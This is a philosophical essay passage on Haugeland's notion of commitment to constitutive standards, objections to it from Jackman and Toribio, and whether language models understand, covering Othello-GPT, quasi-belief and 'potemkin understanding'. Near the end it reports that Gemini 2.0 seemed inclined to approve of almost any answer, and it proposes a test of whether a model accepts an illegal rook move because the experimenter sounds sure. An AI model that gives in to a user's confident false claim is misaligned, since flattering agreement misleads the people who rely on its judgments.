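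Suppose she glances at the corner of the board and sees a rook, then a moment later sees the same piece move diagonally. These two observations conflict only because rooks can't move diagonally. Without that rule, they would be as compatible as seeing a man in a hat and seeing the same man ride a bicycle. Something must have gone wrong, so she looks again. The piece may have been a bishop, or her opponent may be cheating.

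*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* gives a similar example. Someone sees what looks like a deer across a field, walks closer and finds a cow. If deer could turn into cows, both observations might be right. Since they can't, the many close views of a cow outweigh the one distant view of a deer. In Haugeland's picture, the observations "gang up on" the odd one out. Without the standard, we might as well say that the person's word "deer" had always meant "deer or distant cow", and that they had made no mistake.

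This works only if people stand by the standard. If a player decided that rooks must sometimes move diagonally whenever she saw one do so, she could never discover that she had misidentified a piece. Haugeland calls this steadiness *commitment*. A committed player insists that what happens on the board accord with the rules, tries to find out what went wrong when it doesn't, and gives up the game if she can't put it right. Haugeland distinguishes this from agreeing to obey the rules for fear that others will throw her out of the club.

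Chess players can recognise illegal moves, so such moves are conceivable, but the standards of chess rule them out. Haugeland thinks every domain of objects needs an *excluded zone* like this, consisting of things that people could recognise but that don't occur. If everything people could observe counted as possible, the standards would exclude nothing, and following them would be no achievement.

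Commitment looks rather like caring, which Haugeland had treated in 1981 as one more doubtful candidate for X. If we judge commitment from outside, it doesn't rule out the look-up machine, because the programmers will have stored indignant replies to every illegal move, and the machine will protest just as a human player would. But on Haugeland's account, constitutive skills monitor the *results* of mundane skills. A player has to take the piece for a rook, take the move for a diagonal one, and find that the two don't fit. The look-up machine never takes anything for a rook, so it has no findings that could conflict. Understood in this way, commitment is a further, demanding condition on what happens inside the system.

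### Two objections

Henry Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* argues that Haugeland makes the standards too hard to challenge. On Haugeland's account, observations can conflict with one another, but they can't show that a standard is false, and anyone who changes a standard is playing a different game. That is plausible for chess, where letting rooks move diagonally would create a variant. But suppose it turned out that all cats had always been robots. We would surely say that we had been wrong about cats. On Haugeland's account, being an animal is part of what it is to be a cat, so we would have to say that there had never been any cats.

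Jackman makes the same point about rationality, which Haugeland treats as the constitutive standard for beliefs. If a set of beliefs seems irrational, an interpreter should first try to explain the irrationality away and, if that fails, stop attributing beliefs. But nearly everyone's beliefs contain inconsistencies, so strictly speaking they would fall in the excluded zone.

The objection about cats seems right. Haugeland does say that constitutive skills are open to revision outside games, and that scientists often have to find out whether there is an intelligible game to play. But if they can find that out, they should also be able to find out that they have misunderstood the rules of a game that was there all along. Jackman proposes that both kinds of skill should be open to correction, so that someone who understood cats would be prepared, given enough evidence, to revise even the belief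 that cats are animals.

A cogency condition can handle the objection about rationality more easily than Haugeland's later account. It requires outputs to make sense "consistently", which leaves room for lapses, whereas Haugeland's later account requires the excluded zone to be empty. The pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger has beliefs about numbers, even though some of those beliefs are inconsistent with others.

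Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, objects to Haugeland's treatment of biology. Haugeland imagines a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of the yellow ones where it evolved are poisonous. A healthy bird of this species then refuses a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland argues that we have no biological grounds for saying the bird mistook it for a poisonous one. The bird's detector responded to yellow, as it evolved to do, and we can use a biological standard only to judge whether the detector is working.

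Toribio thinks the bird did make a mistake. It used yellow as a sign of poison, and this time the sign was misleading. She compares the bird to someone who falls down the stairs outside her house because an optical illusion makes her see ten steps instead of twelve. Her eyes and brain are working normally, but she has misrepresented the stairs. If she had fallen because of arthritis, her body would have failed, but she wouldn't have been wrong about anything. Toribio calls errors like the bird's *mindless misrepresentation* and thinks biological theories can explain them.

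In her view, they can't explain *cognitive error*, for which we hold someone responsible. Her example is Joe, a trained logician. He knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, but he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. His statement would be false even if nothing he ever did depended on the size of St. Louis. We can ask him for his reasons, and he can see for himself where they went wrong. He should have done better, but it makes no sense to tell the bird that it should have.

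The law makes a similar distinction. Toribio describes a case in Sudan in which Ngok Keir heard noises in a field, thought they came from a marauding monkey, and threw his fish spear, killing a woman who was cutting grain. The court did not blame him for the error and found him not guilty, because monkeys often raided the crops there and spearing them was legal. His mind was working properly, even though he was terribly wrong.

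Toribio's distinction weakens Haugeland's case against biology but leaves his account of commitment mostly intact. Joe could catch his error by comparing his own beliefs, which is what constitutive skills are for. Whether he is to blame for the error seems to be a separate matter. A tired child who makes the same mistake has also contradicted herself, but few people would blame her.

### Applying this to language models

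A language model can't be a look-up machine like Block's, because even a trillion parameters can't store anything like 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Block could set the size objection aside because he was arguing about a definition, but the objection matters when we ask what to conclude about a real system. If a model gives sensible answers to long, varied questions that nobody has asked before, it must be working out at least some of them. This doesn't show that how it works them out amounts to understanding, and the model could still have memorised its answers to familiar questions.

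Experiments are needed to tell whether any model meets the stronger condition internally. There is good evidence that Othello-GPT does, at least in part, because changing the internal activity that represents a disc changes which moves the network treats as legal. Nobody has comparable evidence about everything a general chatbot discusses.

In 2025 David Chalmers proposed the term *quasi-belief*, which lets people describe such systems without first settling whether they understand. A system has a quasi-belief that something is true if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. A chatbot that consistently gives Springfield as the capital of Illinois, and plans a visitor's route to the state government accordingly, has a quasi-belief that Springfield is the capital. So does the look-up machine, if its programmers wrote Aunt Bertha's replies to fit that belief.

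Attributing a quasi-belief still requires saying which system has it. Within a single conversation, any one of the chatbot Meena's ten answers about the ocean might have been coherent enough to count as a quasi-belief, but no interpretation of the model as one speaker makes sense of all ten.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they defend the view that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and understanding in the full sense, though they leave consciousness aside. They start from everyday observations, such as that a chatbot answers questions, and argue that anything that answers questions knows things, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. The first step is problematic because the look-up machine also appears to answer questions. They must either accept that it has beliefs too or explain why it only seems to answer.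 The second option looks better, but it requires them to consider how a system produces its replies.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take the opposite view in *The AI Con* (2025). They describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text, and argue that readers supply the meaning by imagining a mind behind the words. This describes ELIZA's users well, but it is less convincing for outputs that a program can check. When Gemini 2.5 Pro solved river-crossing puzzles, whether its crossings were legal did not depend on how a reader interpreted them. A critic can accept this and still deny that the model understood what a river was.

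Haugeland's demand for commitment suggests a different test for these models: whether they hold to a standard when someone pushes against it. The experiments on potemkin understanding give some reason to doubt that the models of that time would pass, since Gemini 2.0 seemed inclined to approve of almost any answer. An experimenter could test newer models by insisting that a rook has just moved diagonally and that the move is legal. An objection wouldn't establish commitment, since the model may only have learned to object, but a model that accepted the move because the experimenter sounded sure wouldn't be holding anyone to the rules of chess.
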